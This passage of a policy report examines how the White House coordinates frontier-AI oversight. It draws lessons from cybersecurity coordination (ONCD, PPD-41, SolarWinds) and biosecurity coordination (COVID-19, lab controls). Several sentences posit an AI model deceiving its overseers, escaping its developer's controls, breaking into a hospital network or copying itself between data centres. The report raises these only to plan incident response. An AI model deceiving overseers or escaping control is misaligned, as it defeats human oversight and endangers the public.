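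People disagree about who won. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to the vice president, thought Sacks had won the battle over timing and "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* cited the signed order as proof that those who want AI to advance faster were still in charge. Cooksey has the better case on the text alone. But Sacks got the review period cut by two-thirds without holding a White House job, and Axios reports that he and a deputy director of the National Economic Council had also pushed for the ban on licensing.

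By September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), but anyone with access to the president could still reopen their conclusions. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that over the summer the administration circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for leading AI companies, but the order stalled. Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump about a proposed regulator, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the September accord grew partly out of ideas Zuckerberg began considering at a state dinner a week earlier.

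### Borrowed powers

Opponents of White House coordination object first that the president's staff cannot give a company a legally binding order. Supporters answer that the staff can direct departments that have this power, and that companies know it. Anthropic did disable two models in June, and OpenAI changed Sol.

Those episodes also show the risk of using a power that Congress wrote for something else. The export controls on Anthropic came ten days after Trump signed the order, before anyone could have set up the order's classified tests. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order gave Commerce only an advisory role in that testing, yet Commerce imposed the controls, apparently on a tip from another company. In an earlier dispute, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk was an unconstitutional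 abuse of executive power. If the government relies on improvised legal grounds, a court might block its order in the middle of an emergency.

Industry reacted by asking for clearer rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes executives who had backed Trump's deregulation and now called his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. In July, Bloomberg reported, Bessent helped draft a plan for an independent AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission, modeled on Finra, the industry-funded body that supervises stockbrokers. Bessent was one of the officials who ran the White House process, and the plan was a way to move some of its work elsewhere. Part of the plan's appeal was that developers would know what to expect.

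A more modest remedy would keep the White House process and give it legal force. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the June order set up the framework for a workable system and failed only to make it mandatory. Congress could do so by requiring developers to submit covered models and naming the official who may hold a model back. Congress would also need to widen the test beyond hacking.

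### Oversight and memory

Congress has less control over the president's staff than over a department. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council* notes that the national security adviser and the NSC's staff don't need Senate approval, and that the public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to request White House files. OSTP is more open. Its *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report* counts 239 FOIA requests in the 2025 fiscal year, and the House Science Committee called Kratsios as a witness in July. But advice he gives as the president's assistant is confidential, and Congress may find it hard to tell whether he gave it in that role or as OSTP's director.

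The Senate also confirms fewer OSTP leaders than the law allows. Congress authorised up to four Senate-confirmed associate directors, but Blevins and Roan found that the office had all four in place for only about five of its first 45 years. Presidents have preferred to appoint deputies whom the Senate does not vet. Supporters of White House coordination reply that Congress can question the cabinet secretaries who carry out a decision. That works if a secretary signed an order, but it works badly when the important decision was to do nothing, because no secretary took an action that Congress can ask about.

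A change of president also disrupts White House coordination. Each new president reorganises the NSC by memorandum, as Biden did within weeks of taking office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022). OSTP's borrowed staff leave when their terms end. This loss of knowledge would be unusually serious for AI, because officials learn much of what they know about a developer's safety practices through private briefings and personal trust, and their successors cannot look it up in published rules.

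Supporters can argue that temporary staff bring recent knowledge to a field where two-year-old knowledge is nearly useless, and that the next change of president is not due until January 2029. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the technology's turning point will likely come in the three years from May 2026, most of which fall within the current term. Someone who shares their timetable might accept a fast arrangement that will not last if the alternative is a regulator that starts work in 2028. But White House staff also leave during a presidency. In cybersecurity, Congress tried to address both kinds of turnover by giving the National Cyber Director's office its own statute, budget and Senate-confirmed head.

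## How cybersecurity coordination has performed

The White House has tried to coordinate cybersecurity for more than two decades, under conditions much like those of frontier AI. Private companies run many of the systems at risk, more than twenty federal bodies share the work, and the official who coordinates them cannot give any of them orders. The record is therefore some evidence of whether such a coordinator can get agencies to act.

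### From a presidential adviser to an office in law

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law traces the role to President George W. Bush, who put one person in the White House in charge of managing cyber initiatives (Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*). The early arrangement seems to have been weak, since an expert commission was still asking for a White House office for cyberspace in December 2008. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) dates the formal post of Cybersecurity Coordinator to December 2009, under President Obama. The coordinator was a special assistant to the president, responsible for aligning agencies' policies and producing a national strategy. Seven months later, GAO found that the coordinator's authority was still "under development".

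No statute protected the post, and the Trump White House abolished it in May 2018. Its duties went to the senior director for cyber on the NSC staff, which left no official whose whole job was to coordinate cybersecurity across agencies. That November, Congress turned an existing part of Homeland Security into CISA, an operating agency for cybersecurity. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies about their own networks, but it mostly offers private companies help and advice.

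Congress also set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose members included legislators, outside appointees and officials from Homeland Security, the Defense Department, the FBI and the intelligence community. In March 2020 the commission recommended a Senate-confirmed National Cyber Director, with a staff, in the Executive Office of the President. Representative Jim Langevin, who championed the idea, wanted the director to have "the policy and budgetary authority to reach across government". Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in the annual defence bill in January 2021.

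The law gave the director less authority than Langevin described. It made the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity, responsible for coordinating how agencies carry out national strategy. The director also reviews agencies' proposed cyber budgets each year and tells agency heads whether the proposals fit the strategy, but an agency head who disagrees can leave the proposal unchanged.

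Even this small office took a long time to set up, though it had no rules to write and no companies to inspect. The Senate confirmed the first director, Chris Inglis, in June 2021, and Congress provided $21 million that November. According to GAO's *Leadership Is Needed to Address Cybersecurity Threats and Challenges*, the office had about 55 employees in August 2022, nineteen months after the law passed. An AI coordinator created by statute would probably start faster than a regulator, but not fast enough to handle a crisis within the year.

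### Who does what in an incident

The rules for responding to a major cyberattack are older than both CISA and ONCD. President Obama issued them in July 2016 as The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually called PPD-41. They are based on the idea that no single agency has all the powers and expertise needed, according to a Homeland Security fact sheet (CISA's *DHS Role in Cyber Incident Response*). The directive divides the federal response into three kinds of work done at the same time.

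| Work | What it involves | Lead agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat response | Investigating the attack, collecting evidence, identifying the attacker and disrupting the attack | Justice Department, through the FBI |
| Asset response | Helping victims protect and repair their systems, and finding others at risk | Homeland Security, through a centre that later became part of CISA |
| Intelligence support | Analysing the threat and sharing what the intelligence agencies know | Office of the Director of National Intelligence |

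Homeland Security compared a cyber incident to arson, in which the asset responders are the firefighters and the FBI looks for the arsonist (Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination*). The victim handles the consequences for its own business, such as lost revenue, lawsuits and anxious customers.

For a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The NSC's senior committees can order one, or two agencies can request it, and the agencies must form one if the incident hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic. Senior staff from the lead agencies work together in the group and can bring in companies, states or foreign governments. The group does not change anyone's legal authority, and each agency keeps control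 of its own people and equipment unless it agrees otherwise. Policy disputes go to the NSC.

PPD-41 would cover some losses of control over AI. It defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that endangers systems or data, and does not require a human attacker. An AI agent breaking into a hospital's network would qualify. A model deceiving its overseers inside its developer's laboratory probably would not, unless it also compromised a system there.

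The directive also assumes that the company at the centre of an incident is a victim. Officials promise to protect its sensitive information and generally let it decide when to notify other companies and the public. That is sensible when criminals have robbed a bank, but it would be a poor rule for a developer whose own AI agent had escaped, because the developer would have good reason to keep quiet while others were still in danger.

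### SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

In December 2020 the public learned that hackers linked to Russia had entered federal networks through monitoring software made by SolarWinds. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the hackers compromised nine federal agencies. By December 2020 the White House had gone two and a half years without a cybersecurity coordinator.

CISA took the first binding step on December 13, when it used its own statutory power to issue an emergency directive telling federal agencies what they had to do to protect their systems. The NSC activated a coordination group three days later, with officials from CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and support from the NSA, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*.

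The Biden administration formed a second group in early 2021, after hackers whom officials linked to China broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers. It invited companies to take part, which The Washington Times described as a first. That April, the White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) announced that both groups were standing down because far more organisations had patched their systems and there were fewer victims.

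GAO later examined both responses by reading response plans, incident reports and the agencies' own reviews, and by interviewing officials. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO*, the groups gave agencies and companies a useful central place to talk. However, agencies were slow to share information with each other, and investigators had trouble collecting evidence because agencies had preserved their data unevenly.

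A coordination group cannot recover records that an agency never kept, so someone has to require agencies to keep them in advance. GAO thought a presidential order issued since the attacks could help if agencies carried it out well. The president can impose this kind of record-keeping on agencies but not on an AI developer, and an investigation into an escaped model would depend heavily on the developer's logs.

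GAO's review did not establish how much difference the groups made. GAO's Jennifer Franks told Federal News Network that the auditors looked at how the group came together and did not trace the attacks in technical detail. The auditors could not say whether the hackers would have stayed longer without the group.

The Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021 tested the response to an attack on a privately run system. Criminals put ransomware, which locks up data until the owner pays, on the company's business computers. As a precaution, Colonial disconnected some of the systems that controlled the pipeline. According to GAO, this stopped the whole pipeline for a time and caused gasoline shortages across the southeast. It was therefore up to the company to make a decision that affected several states.

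In 2022 Congress passed a law to make operators of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents to CISA. Under PPD-41, agencies already had to alert one another, but only a statute could require private companies to report. Likewise, only a statute could require AI developers to report incidents. Their current duty to do so comes from a task force statement that carries no penalty.

Some people doubted that the abolished coordinator had mattered much. The Cipher Brief's *Keeping the Role of the White House Cyber Security Coordinator in Perspective* argued that agencies handled most of the response anyway. It credited Homeland Security and the PPD-41 procedures with sparing the government serious harm from WannaCry, a ransomware attack that hit some 200,000 computers in at least 150 countries in 2017. WannaCry is weak evidence, because a British researcher found a switch in the malware that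 largely stopped it from spreading. SolarWinds better supports the narrower point that agencies handle most of the response, since they organised one without a coordinator. But a coordinator's main work is getting agencies to spend money and fix weaknesses before an attack.

### What GAO found in the plans

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) identified 23 federal bodies with cybersecurity responsibilities. It compared the two documents meant to guide them, the 2018 national strategy and the NSC's 2019 implementation plan, with six features that GAO expects of any national strategy. A strategy should explain its purpose, assess the risks, set goals with ways to measure progress, estimate costs, assign roles and fit with other plans.

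The NSC's plan contained 191 activities. It placed 35 in the top tier, which a body within the NSC would coordinate. Ten organisations led or shared the lead on those 35, with the NSC leading or co-leading 15 and Homeland Security 14. The plan gave no goals and timelines for 46 of the 191 activities, and it did not identify the resources needed for 160.

Monitoring was just as loose. NSC staff said they checked in with agencies periodically, but the agencies judged their own progress. The staff could not describe which duties the senior director for cyber had taken over from the coordinator. GAO concluded it was unclear who was responsible for carrying out the plan and holding agencies to it. It suggested Congress create a White House leadership position with enough authority for the job, "for example, over budgets and resources".

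Congress created ONCD less than four months later, and GAO marked its suggestion as implemented, although the director's only power over budgets was to review them and give advice. In 2024 GAO applied the same six tests to the new office's work.

| | 2020 review | 2024 review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 2018 strategy, 2019 plan | March 2023 strategy, July 2023 plan |
| Coordinator | NSC staff | ONCD, under the oversight of NSC staff |
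| Planned work | 191 activities | 69 initiatives |
| Features fully present, out of six | Three | Four |
| Deadlines | Goals and timelines missing for 46 activities | A completion date for every initiative |
| Costs | Resources missing for 160 activities | No cost estimate for any initiative |
| Measures of results | Incomplete | None |

Management had improved. ONCD met monthly with the official responsible for each agency's share of the work, and could escalate disagreements to assistant and deputy secretaries. Its staff told GAO that agencies had finished 10 of the 11 initiatives due by the end of September 2023. GAO criticised the office in a draft for not explaining how agencies would settle conflicts, but withdrew the criticism after ONCD supplied more information.

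The office resisted GAO's other two criticisms. GAO wanted it to measure results, such as whether ransomware attacks were doing less damage, as well as count finished tasks. GAO pointed out that the Treasury already collected figures on ransomware, which came to about $886 million in 2021. ONCD replied that good measures of this kind did not yet exist anywhere in cybersecurity, and that GAO's own examples counted activity. Some did, including the number of security alerts issued and the number of operations against hackers. The ransomware total comes closer to measuring harm, though it can also rise because more victims report their losses.

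In the dispute over costs, ONCD said it could not publish estimates because OMB, another White House office, restricts what agencies may disclose about future budgets. ONCD had a voice in the budget through its links to OMB, but OMB still controlled the process. The two offices had jointly sent agencies a memorandum on their cyber spending priorities, and one of ONCD's deputy directors had also held a senior OMB post.

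In September 2025 GAO wrote to the newly confirmed national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, about recommendations that were still open. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), ONCD still rejected the one on cost estimates but promised to include measures of results in the 2026 update of its plan. GAO also wanted ONCD to lead a strategy against the threat quantum computers pose to encryption. ONCD's staff were open to the idea but said it depended on whether the new director agreed.

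The letter also contains some evidence that coordination can work without the power to compel agencies. GAO cannot order an agency to act, yet only 515 of the 4,310 cybersecurity recommendations it had made since 2010 remained open. Agencies did not carry out every closed recommendation, but across all subjects they had implemented 70 percent of GAO's recommendations within four years. Public findings and the threat of a congressional hearing do get agencies to act, but they take years to work. That is much more acceptable for weak passwords at a benefits office than for a model that has begun to evade its developer's controls.

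### Plans and actual security

An audit of plans can show whether a task has someone responsible for it, a deadline and funding. Work that lacks these will probably go badly. But the audit cannot show that networks are harder to break into. Agencies could finish all 69 initiatives on time while attackers improved faster, or finish half of them and avoid serious breaches by luck.

In its 2020 scorecard, GAO rated the strategy and plan as satisfactory on roles and coordination because they named a lead for each activity, yet it found in the same review that nobody clearly led the whole effort. A plan for frontier AI could pass the same test by naming separate leads for hacking tests, biological risks and export controls, and still leave nobody responsible for loss of control.

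Direct tests would be better evidence. Officials could hire hackers to attack each agency every year and time how long its staff took to notice. OMB did something closer to this in 2018, when it rated 74 percent of federal agencies as at risk or at high risk. Such ratings would still not prove that a coordinator had caused any improvement, since budgets, software and attackers also change. GAO never compared agencies that worked closely with ONCD against similar ones that did not, which would be hard to do with only one national coordinator at a time.

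The same problem already affects AI policy. By January 2027 the Super Intelligence Force may be able to report that every company in the September accord has hired an external auditor on time. Completing that task would not establish whether the companies can keep their agents inside a test network. Somebody would have to test that by attacking the network or giving an agent a reason to leave it.

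### The office in 2026

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had the chance to lead on AI when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in the spring. The cyber risk involved banks, utilities and the intelligence agencies, and Congress had created the office for just this kind of problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the lead instead. Frazier cites a Politico report that Bessent pressed for an executive order partly because he thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly on the danger to infrastructure and the financial system.

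Neither man had advance notice that Trump would withdraw the order in May. The version Trump signed in June gave Cairncross only a right to be consulted on frontier models.

Cairncross's background was part of the trouble. Inglis had served on the Solarium Commission, and his successor, Harry Coker, had been the NSA's executive director. Cairncross had been a Republican Party executive and head of a foreign aid agency, and he told the Senate that he had no technical background in cybersecurity. He did hold technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders after the June export controls, Axios reports, but his head of policy, Thomas Lind, left the same month and later joined OpenAI.

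The office was also small for the work. The president's budget would keep it at 85 full-time staff while cutting its funding by $3 million. They were supposed to oversee a national strategy and deal with AI. The strategy, published in March, is seven pages long (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

Cairncross left in November, and officials gave contradictory accounts of why. Axios first heard that the departure was amicable and that he wanted to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate. *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites later reports that Stephen Miller, the new White House chief of staff, had pushed him out. One official said Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, while others insisted that he had resigned. *National Cyber Director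 Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reports that he had been a close ally of the president but lost favour in clashes with other officials over AI security.

Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. She was to serve as acting director at first. Within days the White House decided to nominate her for the permanent post and gave the acting job to Jay Clayton, who already led both the intelligence community and the AI task force (Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). Davies will advise Clayton while she waits for Senate confirmation.

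This was the office's third gap between confirmed directors in under four years. An acting director ran it for ten months in 2023, and Cairncross did not take over until seven months into Trump's second term. The White House abolished the old coordinator's post on its own, but it cannot do the same to this office, which was created by statute. Congress meant Senate confirmation to confer standing, but it has also helped leave the office without a permanent head for long stretches.

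CISA has had similar trouble. It has lost about a third of its staff, and Senator Elissa Slotkin put the cuts at 1,000 people and $385 million in a November hearing (Gooding (2026), in *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*). The agency has had no confirmed director for almost two years, and Nick Andersen has led it as acting director since February (Matishak (2026), in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). Two senators have said they will place holds on the latest nominee, Michael LoSapio.

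The cuts weaken coordination, and no change to ONCD's powers would repair that. In an incident like SolarWinds, a National Cyber Director can call a meeting within the hour, but CISA has to send people who understand the compromised software. An AI coordinator who relied on CAISI's small staff of testers would face the same limit.

### A stronger statute or the president's confidence

Frazier blames much of ONCD's weakness on its design. The law gave the director a broad mission and few powers, so influence depends on personalities. Frazier would first give the office more money for technical experts, then have Congress strengthen the director's legal position, using the US Trade Representative as a model.

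The State Department led trade negotiations through the 1950s. Congress thought diplomats were letting foreign policy drive trade decisions, so in 1962 it created a trade negotiator in the Executive Office of the President. It later gave the office more money and legal authority. By the end of the 1970s, the law made the Trade Representative the country's chief negotiator, with "primary responsibility" for developing trade policy and coordinating how agencies carried it out.

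Frazier would borrow that wording. The National Cyber Director would have primary responsibility within the Executive Office of the President for cyber strategy and "lead responsibility" for the response to new cyber risks. The director would also check that agencies' regulations did not contradict one another or the national strategy, and would gain authority over cyber spending across the executive branch. Had this been law, Cairncross could have cited it when Bessent took over in the Mythos case.

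This probably would not have been enough. John Costello and Mark Montgomery, whom Frazier quotes, wrote when ONCD was new that the director's effectiveness "hinges on their proximity to—and the confidence of—the president". Frazier treats this dependence as a flaw that Congress can reduce. It may also be a limit on what Congress can do, because no law can make a president listen to an adviser.

Events in 2026 mostly fit the second reading. Cairncross was by law the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity, but Bessent led. David Sacks held no White House job in May but helped stop the order. Clayton got the cyber post because Trump already relied on him for intelligence and AI. Six months of one administration is a small sample, and decisions in this White House depend unusually heavily on personal relationships. But a president who disregards the legal role of "principal advisor" could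 also disregard an assignment of "primary responsibility".

The Trade Representative's strength comes from the office's work as well as from those words. The office conducts negotiations, and under the Trade Act of 1974 it can impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices, subject to the president's direction. Other departments therefore need its cooperation to get certain things done. ONCD has no comparable task, so a department can buy software, warn a bank or restrict an AI model without the director's cooperation.

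For that reason, the budget power is the most useful part of Frazier's proposal. If an agency could not submit its cyber budget without the director's approval, its head would have to settle disagreements with ONCD even when the president was busy. The president could still overrule the director, but would have to take a side. Congress could also ask about a clear decision, which it can't do when the director has only offered advice.

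The Cipher Brief proposed instead that each department's chief information officer report directly to the secretary and control the department's cyber budget, so that security had an advocate at every agency. This would help with routine defence, where each department protects its own network. It would do less when departments disagreed about a shared danger, because each secretary would be better advised but would still have the same incentive to protect the department's interests.

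A White House AI director with Frazier's powers would improve on the present arrangement. The director could make the NSA and CISA fund more work on loss of control, and could also stop agencies from issuing conflicting rules, but would still have no authority over developers. If Congress gave another official the power to halt a model, the director could make sure that official had the information and staff to use it.

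## How biosecurity coordination has performed

Biosecurity is a closer comparison than cybersecurity for a catastrophic loss of control over AI. Agencies deal with cyberattacks every week, so they get regular practice at working together. They would get little practice with a loss of control, just as they get little with a severe pandemic or biological attack, which might come once in a generation. A pandemic could also begin with a laboratory accident, and no single department could stop it once it had spread. The comparison is limited because scientists understand how diseases spread much better than they understand how a frontier model might escape its developer.

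### A shared job without a leader

The Health Department tracks human disease, approves vaccines and funds much of the research on dangerous germs. The Agriculture Department protects crops and livestock, and the Defense Department protects troops. Homeland Security watches for signs of an attack, which the FBI would investigate. The intelligence agencies look for weapons programmes abroad. By 2020 sixteen departments and agencies had representatives on the government's biodefence coordination team. Many of the people who matter most in an outbreak, such as hospital staff and state health officers, do not work for the federal government.

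GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) repeats a complaint the auditors first made in March 2011, that biodefence lacked "institutionalized leadership" with enough time, authority and money to hold agencies to account. In 2017 GAO found that the government still had no way to use what it knew about biological threats to set budget priorities across agencies. It had also reported twice on long-running problems at a Homeland Security centre that was supposed to combine other agencies' data on disease.

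### The vice president or the health secretary

In October 2015 a bipartisan panel led by Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of Homeland Security, proposed putting the vice president in charge of biodefense. A vice president outranks the cabinet secretaries, has direct access to the president and usually stays for the whole term, which few White House staff do. But like White House staff, a vice president has no legal power over the departments, and would have only as much influence as the president allowed.

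The panel later renamed itself the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, and in its *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) it thanked Congress and White House staff for taking up many of its earlier recommendations. No president has made the vice president's role a standing arrangement. But Congress acted on the panel's call for a national strategy in December 2016, when it ordered four departments to write one.

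The White House published the National Biodefense Strategy in September 2018. It covered natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks in one document and listed more than 240 activities. A presidential memorandum made the health secretary chair of a steering committee with seven other agency heads. A coordination team in the Health Department did the daily work, and the national security adviser led on policy. In this report's terms, the Health Department was a lead agency backed by the White House.

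GAO interviewed officials from all eight agencies for its February 2020 review. They liked the plan on paper, and everyone thought the process for finding gaps was at least somewhat well designed. They were much less sure that anyone could act on the results:

- Officials from four agencies were reluctant to move money away from their core missions to meet a shared need.
- Officials from four agencies said the steering committee had no authority to decide how an agency spent its money.
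- Officials from only one agency thought the committee and its team were well placed to assign new duties when they found a gap.

When GAO asked the Health Department how the group would settle such questions, officials pointed to the ordinary NSC process. GAO read the presidential memorandums behind that process and found no steps for reaching a decision about shared resources. The NSC staff were supposed to approve measures of progress and each agency's role within 120 days of the strategy's release, but had not done so sixteen months later. Officials from two agencies blamed turnover at the NSC for a "lapse in momentum".

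The lead agency also had little money or staff for the work. The Health Department asked Congress for $5 million to run the effort in 2020 and did not get it. Some agencies would not lend the coordination team even one full-time person. Lieberman complained around this time that the strategy's implementation had slowed too much, according to HSToday's *National Biodefense Strategy Hampered by Muddled Roles and Responsibilities, GAO Finds*. The Heritage Foundation (2020) noted that the 2022 budget was the first that might show any effect of the strategy.

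GAO relied mostly on the opinions of officials in the first year of a new process, and its auditors could not interview the NSC's experts. Its findings are good evidence that participants did not know who could make decisions, but weaker evidence of how the arrangement would have performed with more time.

The Health Department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. According to GAO, the department carried out one in August 2020, when the coordination team adopted a system of weighted votes for setting priorities. This was five months after the president had declared a national emergency over COVID-19. In October 2022, a new strategy moved the lead to the White House and abolished the team, and GAO closed the other three recommendations as "no longer valid". The department said it no longer had the authority to carry out two of them, and nobody else had taken over the team's responsibilities.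 The third was for a plan to staff and fund the team, which the department decided was unnecessary because the team no longer existed.

### The offices in the White House

The NSC's role in biodefence has changed with almost every president. President Obama's staff set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 2018 the Trump White House merged it into a directorate that also handled weapons proliferation. Officials who defended the merger said the same people kept doing the work, but the subject no longer had its own senior director. President Biden restored the directorate in 2021.

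In December 2022 Congress tried to make this coordination more permanent by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House. Its job was to advise the president and coordinate agencies before and during an outbreak. HSToday reported that the office's first leader, the retired general Paul Friedrichs, also ran the NSC directorate. He could therefore use both the office's statutory role and the NSC's influence over the security agencies.

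The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness* puts the figure at about 20 and reports that the office held regular meetings on bird flu until the day President Trump returned to power. The Biden staff then left. Trump chose Gerald Parker, a former commander of the Army's infectious disease laboratory, to lead the work. Parker resigned in July 2025, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say*.

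Think Global Health says the office had no director in those six months, while NOTUS says Parker was its head. Briefly's *How Trump Threw Out the Pandemic Playbook* describes the official who resigned as the leader of the NSC's biosecurity directorate. The accounts are compatible if Parker worked from the NSC and never formally became director of the pandemic office. They agree that the office had no staff by mid-2025.

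The office stayed empty for about a year. In early July 2026 the White House borrowed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, from the Health Department to run it, and brought back Rachel Idowu, a government epidemiologist, as a director at the NSC. Former officials told NOTUS that both were capable but that two people were far too few. The White House replied that three of its policy councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Brenner as the office's director and the separate post of global health security coordinator as vacant.

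The office continued to exist because Congress had put it in a statute, but no one remained in it. The director does not need Senate confirmation, so senators had no nominee to question or delay. The National Cyber Director's office has had long gaps between confirmed heads but has kept dozens of staff. An AI coordinator's office created by law could be staffed or left empty, depending on whether the president wanted a coordinator.

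It is hard to say how much harm the empty office did. Former officials criticised the government's response to a record measles outbreak, a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship and a very large Ebola epidemic abroad, but they had an interest in defending their old jobs. Missed deadlines are firmer evidence. A 2025 executive order gave White House staff three to six months to write new rules on dangerous research, and a former official blamed the long delay on constant turnover at the NSC and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

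The Republic of Agora (2026) contains a proposal to try again with an Office of Biopreparedness inside the NSC that would coordinate agencies' biodefence budgets. The office would have the power over budgets that the 2018 steering committee lacked, but it would sit in the part of the White House that presidents find easiest to reorganise.

### COVID-19

When GAO published its review on February 19, 2020, the coronavirus had already reached the United States. Health Secretary Alex Azar, who chaired the biodefence steering committee, was running the response, but he lost the lead a week later.

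| From | Who led | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 29, 2020 | Health Secretary Alex Azar | He headed a new White House task force, with coordination by the NSC staff |
| February 26 | Vice President Mike Pence | He took over the task force; Deborah Birx, an AIDS specialist, soon joined him as response coordinator |
| March 19 | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), for operations | It took over the running of the federal response from the Health Department; Pence's task force still set policy |

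FEMA belongs to Homeland Security and usually deals with hurricanes and floods. Bringing it in made sense because it has regional offices, experience moving supplies and long practice working with governors, and the national emergency Trump declared on March 13 let it spend disaster money in every state. But federal plans had given the Health Department the lead in an epidemic. FEMA took over the response seven weeks after it began, when hospitals were already running short of masks.

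Officials had seen signs of this trouble in 2019, when the Health Department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which a new influenza spread from China to the United States. In its draft findings, the department said that it lacked the money and clear legal authority to lead the other agencies, and that participants were confused about who was responsible for what. In a 2021 review of such exercises, GAO called on agencies to monitor the results routinely.

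GAO later traced several failures to unclear roles. When the government flew Americans home from Wuhan in early 2020, three parts of the Health Department disagreed about which was in charge of the quarantine, and some staff met the passengers without proper protective equipment. In September 2020, GAO urged the department and FEMA to write down who would handle medical supplies as FEMA handed that work back. In January 2022, GAO added the department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government programmes, citing problems that went back more than a decade. A month later, GAO reported that 25 of its 29 biodefence recommendations remained open.

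Other failures had little to do with coordination between departments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out faulty test kits in February 2020, and for most of that month FDA rules kept other laboratories from using their own tests. Both agencies report to the health secretary, who had the formal authority to make them work together. The national stockpile was short of masks because the government had never fully replaced those it used in the 2009 influenza pandemic. The president also played down the danger in public, which no change to the structure of government could have prevented.

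The COVID Crisis Group, a private panel of 34 experts led by the historian Philip Zelikow, emphasized competence more than structure. In its 2023 book, *Lessons from the Covid War*, the group argued that the government had plenty of science and money but had not worked out in advance what officials would do. On this view, a better-placed coordinator would have helped only if they had usable plans and trained people. The group also harshly criticized Trump's conduct.

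Evidence from one pandemic is not enough to separate these causes. The changes of leader coincided with a steep rise in cases, so a bad month may reflect the handover, the virus or both. Pence's appointment put a vice president in charge, as the 2015 proposal recommended, but it is a poor test of that proposal because he took over mid-crisis without the preparation the panel had wanted. The Wuhan flights and the test kits, however, are evidence against the idea that a single responsible department is enough. In February 2026, GAO was still asking two parts of the Health Department to find out how well states and localities could handle an emergency.

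The change of lead in March 2020 is the most useful detail for AI. Officials had weeks during the outbreak to discover that the planned lead could not manage the logistics, but they might have only hours if a model were copying itself between data centres. A law or directive would need to specify in advance who leads while the model is still on its developer's machines, who takes over once it has left them, and who decides whether it has left.

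### Laboratory controls in law and in policy

The government controls dangerous biological research through the select agent programme and a set of White House policies. The change of president in 2025 tested both. Congress gave the select agent programme its present form in 2002, after letters containing anthrax had killed five people.

The programme covers several dozen germs and toxins, including anthrax and the Ebola virus. A laboratory that wants to keep one must register with the CDC if the agent threatens people, with the Agriculture Department if it threatens animals or crops, or with either if it threatens both. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The CDC and the Agriculture Department inspect laboratories, and either can suspend or revoke a registration. Laboratories must report a theft, loss or release immediately, and possessing a listed agent without registering is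 a crime. These rules apply even to private companies that have never received federal money.

The programme has had serious failures. In 2014 dozens of CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax after a laboratory failed to kill the bacteria. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had mistakenly shipped live anthrax for more than a decade. GAO criticised the programme in 2017 because the two departments that inspect laboratories also run their own. The programme can also miss new dangers because it covers only listed pathogens and toxins. The two departments must review the list at least every two years, but a researcher could make an unlisted virus more dangerous without having to register.

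The White House wrote its research policies partly to cover that gap. They apply to work such as gain-of-function research, which changes a germ in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. The government issued policies in 2012, 2014 and 2017. In 2024 it replaced them with a broader policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

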